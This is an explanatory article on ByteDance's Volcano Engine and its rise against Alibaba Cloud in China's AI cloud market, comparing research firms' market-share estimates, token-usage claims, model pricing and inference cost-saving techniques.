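# ByteDance's Volcano Engine and its challenge to Alibaba Cloud in China

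## What did the Financial Times report, and who are the two companies?

Volcano Engine is the cloud computing business of ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns the video app TikTok. It rents out computers over the internet, sells software for handling data and building AI systems, and charges other companies to use ByteDance's AI models. Its largest competitor is Alibaba Cloud, the longtime leader of the Chinese cloud market and part of the e-commerce group Alibaba. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Volcano Engine had climbed to second place in China's AI cloud market, behind Alibaba.

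Eleanor Olcott's article appeared on 20 January or very shortly before, since Lahiri (2026), in *ByteDance Crashes Alibaba's Cloud Party*, was already summarising it at 4:37 that morning. According to Olcott's sources, ByteDance had spent the preceding months hiring more salespeople for Volcano Engine and charging less than its rivals. It was also offering companies custom AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) that ran on its own models. The ranking came from the market research firm IDC. Gülen (2026), in *ByteDance targets Alibaba with aggressive AI cloud expansion*, reports IDC's figures for the first half of 2025: ByteDance had nearly 13% of China's revenue from AI cloud services and Alibaba had 23%.

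The second-place ranking is an estimate by a named firm, but the account of how ByteDance got there comes from people the newspaper did not name. They were employees, customers and competitors of ByteDance, according to Venera Saifutdinova of the business news site Oninvest. Such people are well placed to know, since employees see new colleagues arrive and customers see the prices they are quoted. Competitors have some reason to blame lost contracts on a rival's discounts, but the newspaper did not rely on them alone. A weakness of the account is that neither Gülen nor Saifutdinova gives the number of new salespeople or the size of a typical discount. Saifutdinova wrote that ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, while Keerthi Ramesh of the American Bazaar wrote that it declined to comment.

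The article also included a forecast from Charlie Dai, a vice-president and principal analyst at the research and advisory firm Forrester. In the fullest wording, from MEXC's *ByteDance targets Alibaba cloud dominance with AI bet* (2026), ByteDance's growth and strategy suggest that it "could become one of the dominant players as demand for AI accelerates". Dai cited its wealth of data, its large stock of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), its aggressive pricing and the close ties between its cloud products and its consumer apps. Some retellings shortened the forecast to "a dominant player", which is slightly less precise. Dai gave no date or market share, and the forecast could hold even if Alibaba remained the larger provider. Edison Lee, who heads research on Chinese technology companies at the investment bank Jefferies, was more guarded. Lee thought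 ByteDance had the software and the hardware but lacked deep knowledge of particular industries and experience of serving corporate customers.

### ByteDance and its cloud business

Lee's reservation makes sense because ByteDance still gets most of its revenue from sales and advertising on its consumer apps. Zhang Yiming founded the company in 2012, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and it grew on the news aggregator Toutiao, the short-video app Douyin, Douyin's international counterpart TikTok, and the video editor CapCut. Its revenue was about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to MEXC, which cites figures shown to investors. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) projects the same amount as profit for the whole year.

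ByteDance has had less success selling to companies. Its main earlier attempt was Lark (Feishu in China), a workplace tool for messages, documents and calls. Gülen counts it among the ventures that never grew into a large business. But ByteDance leads China in consumer AI. It launched its chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023, and by June 2026 Doubao had 382 million monthly users in China, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen app, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that Caixin (2026) reported.

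Sources disagree about the age of Volcano Engine because ByteDance launched it more than once. KrASIA's *What is ByteDance's new enterprise product Volcano Engine all about?* dates the first launch to late June 2020. ByteDance officially introduced the business on 10 June 2021. At that point it sold the techniques behind ByteDance's own apps, above all the recommendation algorithm that decides which video or article a user sees next, and did not yet sell conventional cloud computing. *ByteDance Seeks to Monetize Its Recommendation Tech With Launch of Volcano Engine* (Ding, 2021) lists the online retailer JD.com, the phone maker Vivo, the carmaker Geely and China Construction Bank among the early clients. ByteDance's main example was an unnamed e-commerce firm that it said had doubled the value of the goods sold on its site with the algorithm's help.

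Euronews (2021) reported that growth in ByteDance's consumer businesses was likely to weaken, and cited a person close to the matter who said the company would add public cloud services, meaning computing capacity that any business can rent. ByteDance launched these on 2 December 2021, with 78 services ranging from basic computing and storage to video distribution, data processing and AI, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's Cloud Service Volcengine Releases Full Range of Cloud Products* (2021). The company aimed to reach 100,000 customers within three years with the help of 1,000 partner firms. Tan Dai, then the general manager, told Chinese media that it would focus mainly on connected vehicles. Gabriella's *ByteDance launches cloud computing targeting V2X field* lists the carmakers NIO and Changan among the existing customers.

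ByteDance entered the cloud market late. Caixin's *Amid Platform Crackdown, TikTok-Owner ByteDance Looks to the Cloud* (2021) reported that Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, already dominated it. A company that had run its website on Alibaba's servers for years had little reason to move it to a newcomer's.

Generative AI gave ByteDance newer services to sell. In April 2023, while Alibaba and Baidu were racing to build rivals to ChatGPT, Volcano Engine released an updated platform on which other companies could train their own large models, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Cloud Unit Lures AI Ventures With New Products* (2023). This made it a supplier to companies competing to build chatbots. That June it opened Volcano Ark, a service through which businesses could adapt, test and run finished models. The models came from other developers at first because ByteDance's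 own were still at an early stage, according to TMTPost's *Bytedance Launches AI Cloud Service Platform Volcano Ark*.

The Doubao models for companies followed in May 2024, under the same name as the chatbot. Fortune (2024) reported on a price war in Chinese AI that month. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades* (Zhang, 2025) reports that use of the models then grew 137-fold in a year, to 16.4 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the small units in which providers count AI use). Zhang puts Volcano Engine's 2024 revenue at more than 12 billion yuan, or about $1.7 billion.

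According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026), ByteDance announced on 30 July 2026 that it would combine Volcano Engine with Feishu's marketing, sales and customer-service staff. Tan still runs the business and leads the merged organisation, called Creativity Service Platform.

### Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud's revenue in 2024 was more than 80 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?*, more than six times Volcano Engine's. Lahiri gives the revenue of Alibaba's cloud division as $5.59 billion in the latest quarter before the *Financial Times* article, up 34%, or about $1.4 billion, on a year earlier. That increase is not far short of Volcano Engine's revenue for the whole of 2024. Volcano Engine could therefore grow much faster than Alibaba Cloud in percentage terms for some time and still fall further behind in revenue.

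The two companies also sell AI differently. Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models for free. Lahiri reported that they had been downloaded more than 700 million times, and that investors hoped they would bring in cloud customers but expected little revenue from the models themselves. ByteDance offers some of its most advanced models only through Volcano Engine. According to KrASIA, Alibaba Cloud tries to sell the whole range together, from machines to models, while Volcano Engine, which faces stiffer competition in ordinary computing, relies on GPUs and access to models for growth.

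### What an AI cloud sells

AI cloud means computing, software and models for AI that a provider sells over the internet. IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm Frost & Sullivan that divides AI cloud into three layers: infrastructure, platform and models. The industry calls these infrastructure as a service (IaaS), platform as a service (PaaS) and model as a service (MaaS). A furniture retailer that wants software to answer its customers' questions could buy at any of the three layers.

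At the bottom layer, the retailer rents servers with GPUs by the hour or by the month. Its own engineers download a model, install it, connect it to the website and repair it when it breaks. This gives the retailer a great deal of control, but it also pays for the servers overnight, when no customers are asking questions.

One layer up, the provider also supplies tools, so the retailer doesn't have to build its own for each step. The retailer might upload several years of customer correspondence, adjust a model so that its answers resemble those of the best staff, test the result and put it into service. The training platform that Volcano Engine updated in April 2023 is part of this layer.

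At the top layer, the retailer's website sends each question over the internet to a finished model, such as one of the Doubao or Qwen models, which returns an answer. The retailer doesn't rent a machine or train a model, and it pays for each request according to its length. This is the simplest way to start. It is also the easiest to leave, because switching suppliers can mean little more than sending the requests to a different address. Products can span more than one layer. Volcano Ark, for example, provides finished models as well as tools for adapting and testing them.

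Each such answer comes from inference, which means running a trained model to respond to a request. A developer first trains the model by feeding it enormous quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, which may take months and a great deal of money. Inference happens each time somebody asks a question. One answer costs very little, but the provider has to produce it on a GPU that could be doing other work, and a popular service has to produce millions of answers a day.

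Providers charge for inference by the token. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one, or a comparable unit of an image or video. The model reads input tokens (the question) and produces output tokens (the answer), which usually cost more. In July 2025, according to Zhang's figures, one of the cheaper Doubao models cost 0.15 yuan per million input tokens and 1.5 yuan per million output tokens. Suppose each of the retailer's requests contains 2,000 input tokens, made up of the customer's question and the relevant catalogue pages, and gets a 500-token reply. The input would cost 0.0003 yuan and the output 0.00075 yuan, so a million requests would cost 1,050 yuan, or about $150.

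IDC describes an agent as software that understands from the context what somebody needs, calls on several computer systems and completes the task itself. When a customer writes to ask about a late delivery, a model on its own can write a polite reply, while an agent can look up the order in the warehouse system, find that the van never left, book another day and tell the customer. In 2025, Tan said in Zhang's report that "software is now executing tasks, not just enabling them." A custom agent is one that a provider or its customer sets up for a single company, with access to that company's documents and software. Volcano Engine's platform for building them is HiAgent. Agents also matter to a cloud business because an agent may call the model many times during one job, to plan, to read what each system returns and to decide on the next step, and each call uses tokens.

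A provider could handle more model requests than any other in China and still earn far less than a rival that rents out machines. IDC counted 536.7 trillion tokens of model use in China in the first half of 2025. KrASIA multiplied that volume by the price of one Doubao model, 0.0005 yuan per thousand tokens, and valued the entire market for model services at roughly 500 to 600 million yuan. The half-year's tokens alone come to about 270 million yuan at that price, so the estimate fits a full year. It is rough because prices vary between models and output costs more than input. Even if it is several times too low, the whole market was then worth at most a few per cent of Alibaba Cloud's revenue. Volumes have risen steeply since. For 2025 as a whole, IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens in the enterprise market, sixteen times the figure for 2024, according to Cheng in *How ByteDance’s Volcano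 Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*.

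## Is Volcano Engine China's second-largest AI cloud, and by what measure?

Most estimates rank Volcano Engine second to Alibaba in AI cloud revenue, though one for 2025 ranked it third, behind Baidu. It ranks first in the much smaller market for ready-made models billed by the token, and outside the top three in cloud computing as a whole. The AI cloud ranking mostly reflects who rents out the most machines, because those rentals still bring in most of the revenue.

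### The $390 million figure

Gülen gives IDC's revenue shares for the first half of 2025 (23% for Alibaba and nearly 13% for ByteDance) and a figure of $390 million, which could be either ByteDance's revenue or the whole market's. Saifutdinova read it as the whole market's. That can't be right, because ByteDance's share would then have been only about $50 million in six months, while Volcano Engine had revenue of about $1.7 billion the year before and was relying on AI for its growth. If the $390 million is ByteDance's revenue, the market was worth about $3 billion (390 million divided by 0.13) and Alibaba's share about $690 million.

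IDC's other estimates for the same six months are consistent with the larger market size. AI infrastructure brought in 19.87 billion yuan, according to iTiger, a brokerage's website. Model services brought in another 1.29 billion, according to 环球网's *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%*. The total is 21.2 billion yuan, or about $2.9 billion. Infrastructure makes up 94% of it, so a provider is unlikely to have come second without renting out a large number of GPUs.

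ByteDance has a far smaller share of the overall cloud market, about 3% according to Ramesh. Omdia, another research firm, valued cloud infrastructure services in mainland China at $13.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. It gave Alibaba 36%, Huawei 16% and Tencent 9%, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Three per cent of that market would be about $400 million a quarter, close to Volcano Engine's average quarterly revenue in 2024. At least three suppliers are therefore larger than ByteDance for ordinary cloud services such as running websites and storing databases.

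### Three estimates for 2025

IDC, Omdia and Frost & Sullivan have each published an estimate for the whole of 2025. The newspaper 证券时报 (*Securities Times*) reported IDC's in *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元*. Omdia's appeared in 新浪网's *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！* (2026), and IT168 reported Frost & Sullivan's. Multiplying each market total by each share gives rough revenues for the two companies:

| Research firm | AI cloud market, 2025 | Alibaba | Volcano Engine | Volcano Engine's rank |
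|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 68.4 billion yuan | 29.7% (20.3 billion) | 14.7% (10.1 billion) | Second |
| Omdia | 56.7 billion yuan | 38.1% (21.6 billion) | 20.4% (11.6 billion) | Second |
| Frost & Sullivan | 59.6 billion yuan | 40.1% (23.9 billion) | 13.4% (8.0 billion) | Third |

Alibaba's first place looks secure, since IDC, Omdia and Frost & Sullivan all put it at least 10 billion yuan ahead. Volcano Engine was about half Alibaba's size in AI cloud on IDC's and Omdia's figures, and about a third on Frost & Sullivan's. The three firms roughly agree on Alibaba's revenue, with the highest estimate less than 20% above the lowest, but for Volcano Engine the gap is nearly 50%. One likely reason is that Alibaba is listed and publishes its cloud revenue every quarter, while ByteDance is private and analysts have less information.

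The three firms also define the market differently. Frost & Sullivan adds up all three layers of AI cloud. Omdia has separate segments for AI infrastructure and model services, and Alibaba led both. IDC's total of 68.4 billion yuan is the hardest to break down. IDC separately valued AI infrastructure at 48.67 billion yuan for 2025 and public model services at 3.07 billion, which leaves about 16.7 billion for something else, perhaps platform software and related services.

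Volcano Engine came third in Frost & Sullivan's ranking mainly because the firm's estimate for Baidu was much higher than IDC's. Frost & Sullivan gave Baidu 16.6% of the market, or about 9.9 billion yuan, while IDC gave it 8.2%, or about 5.6 billion. Frost & Sullivan's figure for Volcano Engine was also about 2 billion yuan lower than IDC's. With IDC's figure, Volcano Engine would have narrowly beaten Baidu to second place in Frost & Sullivan's ranking.

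The difference over Baidu may come from systems installed on customers' own premises. Banks, government offices and state-owned companies often buy AI this way to keep their data in-house. IDC tracks this private market separately, and its list of leading suppliers begins with Baidu and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. SenseTime also came fourth in Frost & Sullivan's AI cloud ranking, with 7.1%, whereas IDC's fourth was Huawei, with 7.9%. Counting more of these installations would produce a ranking much like Frost & Sullivan's, but IT168's account doesn't make clear whether Frost & Sullivan did so.

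IT168 does not name a client who paid for the Frost & Sullivan study, but it repeats much of the study's praise for Alibaba's chips, models and software. Alibaba has also used the category that Frost & Sullivan measured, "full-stack AI cloud", in its advertising. The Omdia figures reached the public with Alibaba's help too, since the post on 新浪网 (Sina) gives Alibaba Cloud as its source. Omdia does sell its research to subscribers, including analyst Lian Jye Su's report on the Chinese AI cloud market in the first half of 2025. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to give IDC's ranking more weight where the research firms disagree, because Alibaba and ByteDance both quote IDC when its figures suit them.

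Alibaba's lead over ByteDance widened in IDC's 2025 figures, but IDC probably did not count the same things in its half-year and full-year reports. Between the two, Alibaba's share rose from 23% to 29.7% and ByteDance's from nearly 13% to 14.7%, so the gap grew from about ten percentage points to fifteen. IDC put the market at about 21.6 billion yuan for the first half and 68.4 billion for the full year, which would mean it more than doubled from the first half to the second. Yet in IDC's separate figures, AI infrastructure grew by only 45%, from 19.87 billion yuan in the first half to 28.8 billion in the second, and model services grew by rather less. Those two categories also account for nearly all of the half-year total but only three-quarters of the full-year total. IDC seems to have widened its definition, and Alibaba's lead may have grown simply because it sells more than ByteDance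 of whatever IDC added.

Omdia's figures are a better guide to how Alibaba's share changed, because the same announcement gives figures for both the first half (35.8%) and the full year (38.1%). Alibaba's lead over Volcano Engine grew only if Volcano Engine gained less than 2.3 points, and both could have gained share from smaller providers. There is decent evidence that Alibaba gained share in 2025, but no good evidence that ByteDance was catching up in revenue.

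### The claim to half the market

Volcano Engine prefers to measure its market share by usage rather than revenue. In late September 2025, while Alibaba Cloud held its annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, Volcano Engine covered the airport and the east railway station with advertisements. They claimed 46.4% of China's "public cloud large model market", KrASIA reported. That figure was its share of the tokens customers used when sending requests to models on a public cloud.

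By then IDC had published a slightly better number for ByteDance. Yicai Global (2025) reported IDC's token shares for the first half of the year as 49% for Volcano Engine, 27% for Alibaba and 17% for Baidu. The digest attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) gives Baidu only 6.8%. With Volcano Engine at a more precise 49.2%, the three shares reported by Yicai leave exactly 6.8% for all the smaller providers together, so the digest probably gave Baidu their figure.

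Cheng reports that Volcano Engine's share for the whole of 2025 was 49.5%. It held its position even though nearly every Chinese cloud provider and developer of large models had entered the market by the end of the year. IDC counts only the tokens that companies use through model services on public clouds. It excludes tokens from models that companies install on their own or rented machines.

Volcano Engine's lead in model services brought in relatively little revenue. IDC put its share of 2025 model-service revenue at more than 40%, or about 1.2 billion yuan of the 3.07 billion total. Its revenue share was a little below its share of tokens because it charged less per token than the average. By IDC's estimates, the 1.2 billion yuan was about an eighth of Volcano Engine's AI cloud revenue, and model services as a whole made up less than 5% of the AI cloud market.

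Alibaba objected at the conference that counting only public use was "like seeing just the tip of the iceberg", according to KrASIA. IDC's count excludes the tokens a company processes when it downloads a Qwen model and runs it privately. Alibaba also wanted analysts to separate a provider's own models from other developers' models that it resells, since Volcano Engine's total includes both. It wanted them to distinguish demanding work, such as complex reasoning, from simple work, such as labelling data.

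Companies' private use of AI models, outside the public model services, does seem to be large. IDC and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimated in 2026 that by February companies had installed enough computing power to produce more than 70 trillion tokens a day with models they run themselves. All the public model services together had handled 9.6 trillion a day at the end of December. The 70 trillion figure measures capacity rather than use, and some of those machines surely stand idle at night or run models other than Qwen. But companies would need to use only about a seventh of that capacity to match public use.

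A Frost & Sullivan ranking was closer to Alibaba's view. It compared developers by daily use of their own models in the first half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen came first with 17.7%, followed by ByteDance's Doubao with 14.1% and DeepSeek, an independent Chinese developer, with 10.3%.

Alibaba's objection is a good one when measuring whose models Chinese companies use, but weaker when measuring who earns money from them. A bank that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines pays Alibaba nothing for the model. Alibaba does earn money if the bank also rents Alibaba's GPUs, but the AI cloud revenue rankings already include that rent.

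The two companies again ran competing advertisements in airports before the Spring Festival of 2026. According to *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (象先志, 2026), Alibaba advertised its share of full-stack AI cloud revenue, and Volcano Engine advertised its share of public model use. Both claims could be accurate because they covered different markets. By October, each company was also claiming first place in a different part of the market for carmakers' cloud services.

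### ByteDance's own tokens

ByteDance also publishes token figures, which are far larger than IDC's. Daily use of Doubao models passed 30 trillion tokens in late September 2025, according to Caixin. IDC's total for the whole year, 1,944 trillion tokens across all providers, averages 5.3 trillion a day. Volcano Engine's 49.5% share of that is about 2.6 trillion a day, less than a tenth of ByteDance's figure.

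The annual average is a little low for a comparison with September, because use of public model services rose sixfold during 2025. Subtracting IDC's first-half figures from its full-year figures gives a closer match, a second-half average of about 7.6 trillion tokens a day for the market and about 3.8 trillion for Volcano Engine. Volcano Engine's figure is still only an eighth of 30 trillion. Even half of the market at its December level would be less than a sixth of 30 trillion.

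Most of the rest evidently came from ByteDance itself. Cheng explains that IDC leaves out the Doubao chatbot, ByteDance's image and video app Dreamina, and the models used inside Douyin and Feishu. Use of the chatbot therefore adds to ByteDance's 30 trillion tokens but not to Volcano Engine's market share. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as customers outside China. But Volcano Engine's 3.8 trillion includes tokens from other developers' models, while ByteDance's 30 trillion counts only Doubao, so paying companies probably accounted for less than an eighth of Doubao's use.

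In 2026 it became easier to confuse ByteDance's total token use with the tokens Volcano Engine sells to customers. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) reported in March that daily token use "at Volcano Engine" had passed 100 trillion. 钛媒体's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？* put Doubao's daily use above 180 trillion by June. IDC counted 2,857.9 trillion tokens across all public model services in the first half of 2026, an average of 15.8 trillion a day. Even if Volcano Engine had sold all of them, that would be less than a sixth of what ByteDance's models were handling in March. If it still had about half the market, its customers were using about 8 trillion a day.

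National totals do little to put these numbers in context. China's use of AI passed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026), and 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode. By those totals, ByteDance's models would have handled about 70% of the country's tokens in March and 36% in June. Such a steep fall while Doubao's own use nearly doubled suggests that the two totals measure different things.

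### The first half of 2026

Volcano Engine has since moved up to second place in Frost & Sullivan's ranking as well. *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026), on the financial news site 金融界, reports that the market grew 123.8% in a year to 58.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Alibaba had 42%, or about 24.4 billion yuan, and Baidu fell to third. The article does not give Volcano Engine's share but reports that Alibaba's was more than twice as large, so Volcano Engine had less than 21%, or about 12.2 billion yuan.

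Alibaba's accounts offer a rough check on these estimates. Alibaba reported 21.3 billion yuan in revenue from AI-related products over the same six months, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. Frost & Sullivan's estimate is about 14% higher, but the two figures may not cover exactly the same products, and a difference of that size would not change the companies' ranking.

On 29 October 2026, Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud again both claimed first place in model services, with 45.1% and 46.6% respectively. Both figures came from the same new IDC study, and this time both were shares of revenue, but Volcano Engine's covered all model services while Alibaba's covered only language models, which read and write text. 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* puts Volcano Engine third in language models with 10.2%, just behind the developer Zhipu.

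The columnist who writes for 钛媒体 as 强调Next worked out how both claims could hold. IDC had valued all model services at 10.63 billion yuan for the half-year, with 47% of it from language models, 32.7% from video generation and the remainder from other kinds of model. Applying the published shares gives approximate revenues:

| Model-service revenue, first half of 2026 | Language models | Video and other models | Total |
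|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine | 0.5 billion yuan | 4.3 billion yuan | 4.8 billion yuan |
| Alibaba | 2.3 billion yuan | 0.35 billion yuan | 2.7 billion yuan |
| Whole market | 5.0 billion yuan | 5.6 billion yuan | 10.6 billion yuan |

IDC did not publish the split for each company, so the figures for Volcano Engine and Alibaba are the columnist's estimates. In one test, the same method gave about 530 million yuan for Zhipu, which matches press reports of IDC's figure. If the estimates are right, nearly 90% of Volcano Engine's model revenue came from something other than text, much of it presumably from Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model, while Alibaba's mix was almost the reverse.

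In 2025 Volcano Engine led by selling a great many cheap tokens, but its lead now seems to depend largely on video. The columnist estimates that video accounted for about 3% or 4% of all tokens sold in the first half of 2026 but a third of the revenue, because a video token cost more than ten times as much as the average non-video token. Volcano Engine could therefore earn 45% of the market's revenue with a tenth of the language-model business, which is the part that most office software and customer-service programs need.

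IDC has also revised its revenue figures for this market. It reported year-on-year revenue growth of 889.4%, which implies revenue of about 1.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. Its original estimate for that period was 1.29 billion, which would put growth at about 724%, so either IDC's data or its definition had changed. The token count was not revised, since the reported growth of 432.5% implies the original figure of 536.7 trillion.

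In May, IDC forecast that companies would use about 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026 and spend about 18.6 billion yuan on model services. By the end of June, they had spent 57% of that amount but used only 7% of the tokens. The token forecast may have used a broader count, and the rise of video helps explain why revenue reached a much larger share of its forecast.

Model services also grew as a share of the AI cloud market. They made up less than 5% of the market in 2025, as IDC measured it. Their revenue of 10.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 equals about 18% of the market as Frost & Sullivan measured it. Combining two firms' figures is risky, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain so large a change. If both firms are roughly right, the increase in percentage points was larger at Volcano Engine, where model services rose from about an eighth of AI cloud revenue in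 2025 to at least 39% in the first half of 2026.

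## How can Volcano Engine charge less than its rivals?

Volcano Engine set very low prices in 2024 because running models was getting cheaper and because it had almost no model revenue to lose. Its engineering still keeps costs down, but Alibaba and other competitors use the same techniques. Its best models are also no longer so cheap. In June 2026 its leading language model cost 7.5 times as much per input token as the one it launched in May 2024.

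### The price war of May 2024

On 15 May 2024, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, presented Doubao as 99% cheaper than the industry standard (Yicai Global, 2024). Doubao Pro, the strongest model in the family, cost 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up*). Cheng puts the reduction at 99.3%, which implies a usual price of about 0.114 yuan per thousand tokens.

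A company with 10,000 employees who each use 40,000 tokens a day would use 400 million tokens daily. It would pay about 320 yuan a day at the new price, compared with about 46,000 at the old level. Over 250 working days, that comes to 80,000 yuan instead of 11.4 million. This calculation favors ByteDance because it counts every token at the input price and uses ByteDance's own figure for the industry average.

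Competitors responded within a week. On 21 May Alibaba cut the prices of some Qwen models by up to 97%, Lim reports, and hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses. The next day the speech-technology company iFlytek cut its price to 0.21 yuan per 10,000 input tokens. That was still 26 times what ByteDance charged, but Cheng writes that other providers soon cut their prices to similar levels. Volcano Engine's price advantage over its largest rivals was therefore brief.

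The price cuts cost the providers little because few companies were paying for models. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reports that Chinese technology companies wanted cheap models to revive their cloud businesses. The digest attached to the article says that growth in the cloud market for companies had slowed to 9.5% in the second half of 2023, and that AI models and related services brought in 6.9% of Baidu's cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024, or about 320 million yuan. A provider could give up most of a sum like that in the hope of selling servers and databases to the customers it attracted. ByteDance had even less revenue to lose because it was only just starting to sell Doubao to companies.

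### Later prices and discounts

Volcano Engine also set low prices for new kinds of model. In December 2024 it launched a Doubao model that understands images, priced at 0.003 yuan per thousand tokens, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024). The 85% cut in the headline is presumably relative to rivals' prices, since the model was new.

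In June 2025 Volcano Engine began to charge according to the length of the input. *使用成本降至三分之一 字节大模型战略升级* (周春媚, 2025) reports that Doubao 1.6 cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the range that companies used most. Longer inputs cost more. For a later model, an unofficial copy of the price list, *doubao-seed-1.8 对话模型*, gives 1.2 yuan for input and 16 yuan for output when the input exceeds 32,000 tokens, and 2.4 and 24 yuan when it exceeds 128,000. Long inputs are more expensive to process because the model has to relate each token to all the earlier ones and keep results for all of them in memory. With a single price, a shop whose customers ask short questions would help pay for a law firm that submits whole contracts.

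Volcano Engine also reduced the number of tokens customers needed. Many models can reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and the provider bills that reasoning as output. *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025) reports that Volcano Engine found reasoning improved results by 31% on average, but customers used it only 18% of the time because it was slow and expensive. In October 2025 it let customers choose among four lengths of reasoning. By its own measurements, the low setting produced 77.5% fewer output tokens with no loss of quality. An answer that had taken 2,000 output tokens would take 450, and its cost would fall from 0.016 yuan to 0.0036 at the same price per token.

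Volcano Engine also sells a savings plan that pools a customer's spending on different models. Cheng explains that a company can use its volume discount on language models to experiment with video more cheaply. This gives customers a reason to try a second Volcano Engine product instead of a rival's. Alibaba Cloud has a similar offer, and its *Savings plans and resource plans* advertises up to 47% off most of Alibaba's own models for customers who commit to a monthly spend.

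Volcano Engine sells monthly subscriptions to programmers and people who use agents. The smaller plan's advertised price of 9.9 yuan a month was a promotion that ran from 8 June to 27 August 2026, according to DoNews' *火山引擎推Agent/Coding Plan限时2.5折优惠* (2026), an automatically generated notice. Subscribers paid that price for two months and then the normal 40 yuan, so a full year would cost about 420 yuan instead of 480, a saving of 12.5%. The larger plan started at 49.9 yuan a month and rose to 200. Both plans included models from other Chinese developers.

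Seedance, the video model, was expensive at first. On 2 April 2026, Volcano Engine opened Seedance 2.0 to companies generally on a pay-per-use basis and dropped an earlier minimum commitment on the order of ten million, presumably in yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026). On 15 June it introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini, which costs about half as much as Seedance 2.0. *涨价与降价并存* (程书书, 2026) gives Mini's price for turning an image into video as 0.023 yuan per thousand tokens, or about 0.5 yuan per second at 720p (basic high definition). A second of video therefore takes about 22,000 tokens, and a 15-second advertisement would cost about 7.5 yuan.

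Alibaba's prices were similar. A week after Mini appeared, Alibaba released HappyHorse 1.1, a video model which cost 0.9 yuan a second at 720p, or 0.54 with a promotional discount. That made it slightly more expensive than Mini but cheaper than the standard Seedance 2.0. 程书书 thinks 0.5 yuan a second is already close to the computing cost, so further price cuts would mean worse video or a loss.

Meanwhile ByteDance was raising prices for consumers. On its video app Dreamina, the price of a 15-second clip rose from about 0.65 yuan to as much as 5 yuan for users who paid to skip the queue. 程书书 blames a shortage of computing power, since users had waited eight to ten hours on the day Seedance 2.0 became available to everyone. ByteDance offered companies a cheaper model instead of charging them more too, probably because one software company that builds Seedance into its product can bring in thousands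 of users.

### How providers make inference cheaper

Tan Dai said of the 2024 price cuts that better technology had made lower costs possible, so the company decided to "cut prices all the way". Cheng names two techniques that Volcano Engine adopted early and on a large scale: using separate machines for the two stages of inference, and storing intermediate results. The best measurements of their effects come from Alibaba. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RTP-LLM*, describe the software that runs models across Alibaba's own businesses. (The first author is Alibaba's Boyu Tan, not Tan Dai.)

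A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads all the request's tokens at once, which keeps the GPU's processors fully occupied. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters and earlier results from memory, so its processors spend much of the time waiting. When one machine does both stages, one customer's very long document can delay other customers' answers. With separate machines, a provider can tune each machine for its stage and add capacity only where it is short.

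Alibaba tried this with a large Qwen model for programmers, using four machines for reading and one for writing, each with eight GPUs. The first token of an answer arrived after 1.3 seconds, compared with 6.3 and 7.1 seconds with SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source systems. Yet all three systems produced about 1,100 tokens a second on the same hardware. Tan and colleagues attribute most of the faster start to better reuse of stored results, so the test shows little about how much the separation alone saves.

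Those stored results are the key-value cache, or KV cache. As a model processes each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the question and the first 499 tokens of its answer to write the 500th. The provider can also keep the cache for the next request. If a furniture retailer's chatbot began every request with the same instructions and catalogue pages, the model would only have to process them once.

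The largest saving in Alibaba's tests came from an internal service that answers employees' questions. Its software began choosing a machine for each request based on whether the machine had already stored a similar beginning and how busy it was. Reused tokens rose from an average of 27 to 84 per request, and Alibaba could cut the machines for reading requests from 80 to 20 without slowing the average response. Reuse can't explain the whole saving, though Tan and colleagues credit it, because requests averaged 340 tokens and the number left to read fell by only about 18%. Most of the saving probably came from spreading the work more evenly across machines.

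This was also an unusually favourable case, because the answers were only six or seven tokens long and nearly all the computation went into processing the input. In a customer-service system for merchants on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the same software increased reuse only from 833 to 840 tokens in requests of 2,500 tokens. The slowest responses still became about a third faster.

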